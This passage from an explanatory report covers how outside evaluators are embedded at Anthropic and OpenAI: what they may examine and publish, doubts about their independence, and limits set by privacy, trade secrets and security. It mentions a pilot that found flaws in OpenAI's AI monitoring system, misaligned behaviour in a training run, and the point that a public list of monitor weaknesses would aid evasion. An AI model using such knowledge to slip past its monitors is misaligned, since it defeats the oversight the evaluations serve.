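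Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

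Evaluators' access has varied considerably. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query the model and read its raw reasoning, but it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR and Redwood Research then took part in a pilot inside OpenAI, separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026), they could read internal code, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building.

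Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR much broader access in October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published on 16 November, describes agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings).

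| Arrangement | People and time | What they can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | A broad summary; they couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Findings without a veto; METR can publicly question redactions |
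| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team for six weeks | OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, with selected models | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The last two rows draw on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) and thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the terms at length.

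METR's new work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It covers misaligned behaviour in one very large training run, and METR can query saved versions of the model and read transcripts and monitoring records from that run. A further assessment of OpenAI's monitors depends on agreement about its scope. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That sounds more like technical help than an audit, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

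Anthropic also treats some evaluators differently from METR, and it plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only the top tier has employee-like access. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in the lowest tier.

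### How independent the evaluators are

Critics say OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research has a list of approved staff and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

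These limits matter because some of the most important evidence on monitoring is about people. To learn why OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, for example, an evaluator would probably have to read that day's messages and question the staff in private. None of the four assessments covers this directly. thezvi complains more broadly that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

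Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that an assessment isn't independent if the company under review has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. That doesn't seem reason enough to dismiss the results, because Apollo Research can publicly explain the limits on its work, and OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But a right to publish findings helps little with questions the agreement excludes.

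Evaluators' independence is another problem. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators reasonably argued in an open letter that nobody should embed in a company with which they have other significant business. But an evaluator without such ties still needs the company's invitation, and may hesitate to publish findings that could keep it from being invited again.

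### Privacy, trade secrets and security

The companies have good reasons to limit access too. An agent's logs can contain customers' names, addresses and private conversations, and according to work cited by Rao and colleagues, companies can't legally share such data without consent. They may also have promised business customers not to share it. Removing names doesn't fully protect customers' privacy. If the shop published the time and details of each refund with a random number in place of the customer's name, somebody who knew when a neighbour's kettle broke could probably find that neighbour's complaint.

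A company can share totals instead, but totals hide individual mistakes. If the shop reports only that it paid $60,000 in refunds last month, readers can't see the extra $360 for the kettle. An auditor could also read the full records on the shop's premises and take away only the findings. That protects customers better than sending out copies, though the auditor still reads private complaints and the public has to trust the auditor's account.

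Trade secrets are harder to separate from the evidence, because details of how a company trained a model may be valuable to a rival and also explain why the model misbehaves. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The bar seems reasonable for a limited period. Having employees observe could stop staff from speaking freely, and METR has asked for private interviews.

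Security can justify some secrecy, because a detailed public list of a monitor's weaknesses would help anyone trying to evade it. In the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only the summary. Waiting to publish the full report until the company has fixed the weaknesses would address much of this concern, especially if the evaluators could check the fixes first. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

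METR's access at Anthropic probably offers the best balance so far, since Anthropic can withhold specific details but can't hide that it has done so. But the access doesn't cover customer data, so an evaluator inside Anthropic can study how the company trains, tests and uses its models, but not what a shop's agent did with a customer's complaint. To find that out, a regulator still has to ask the shop for its records.
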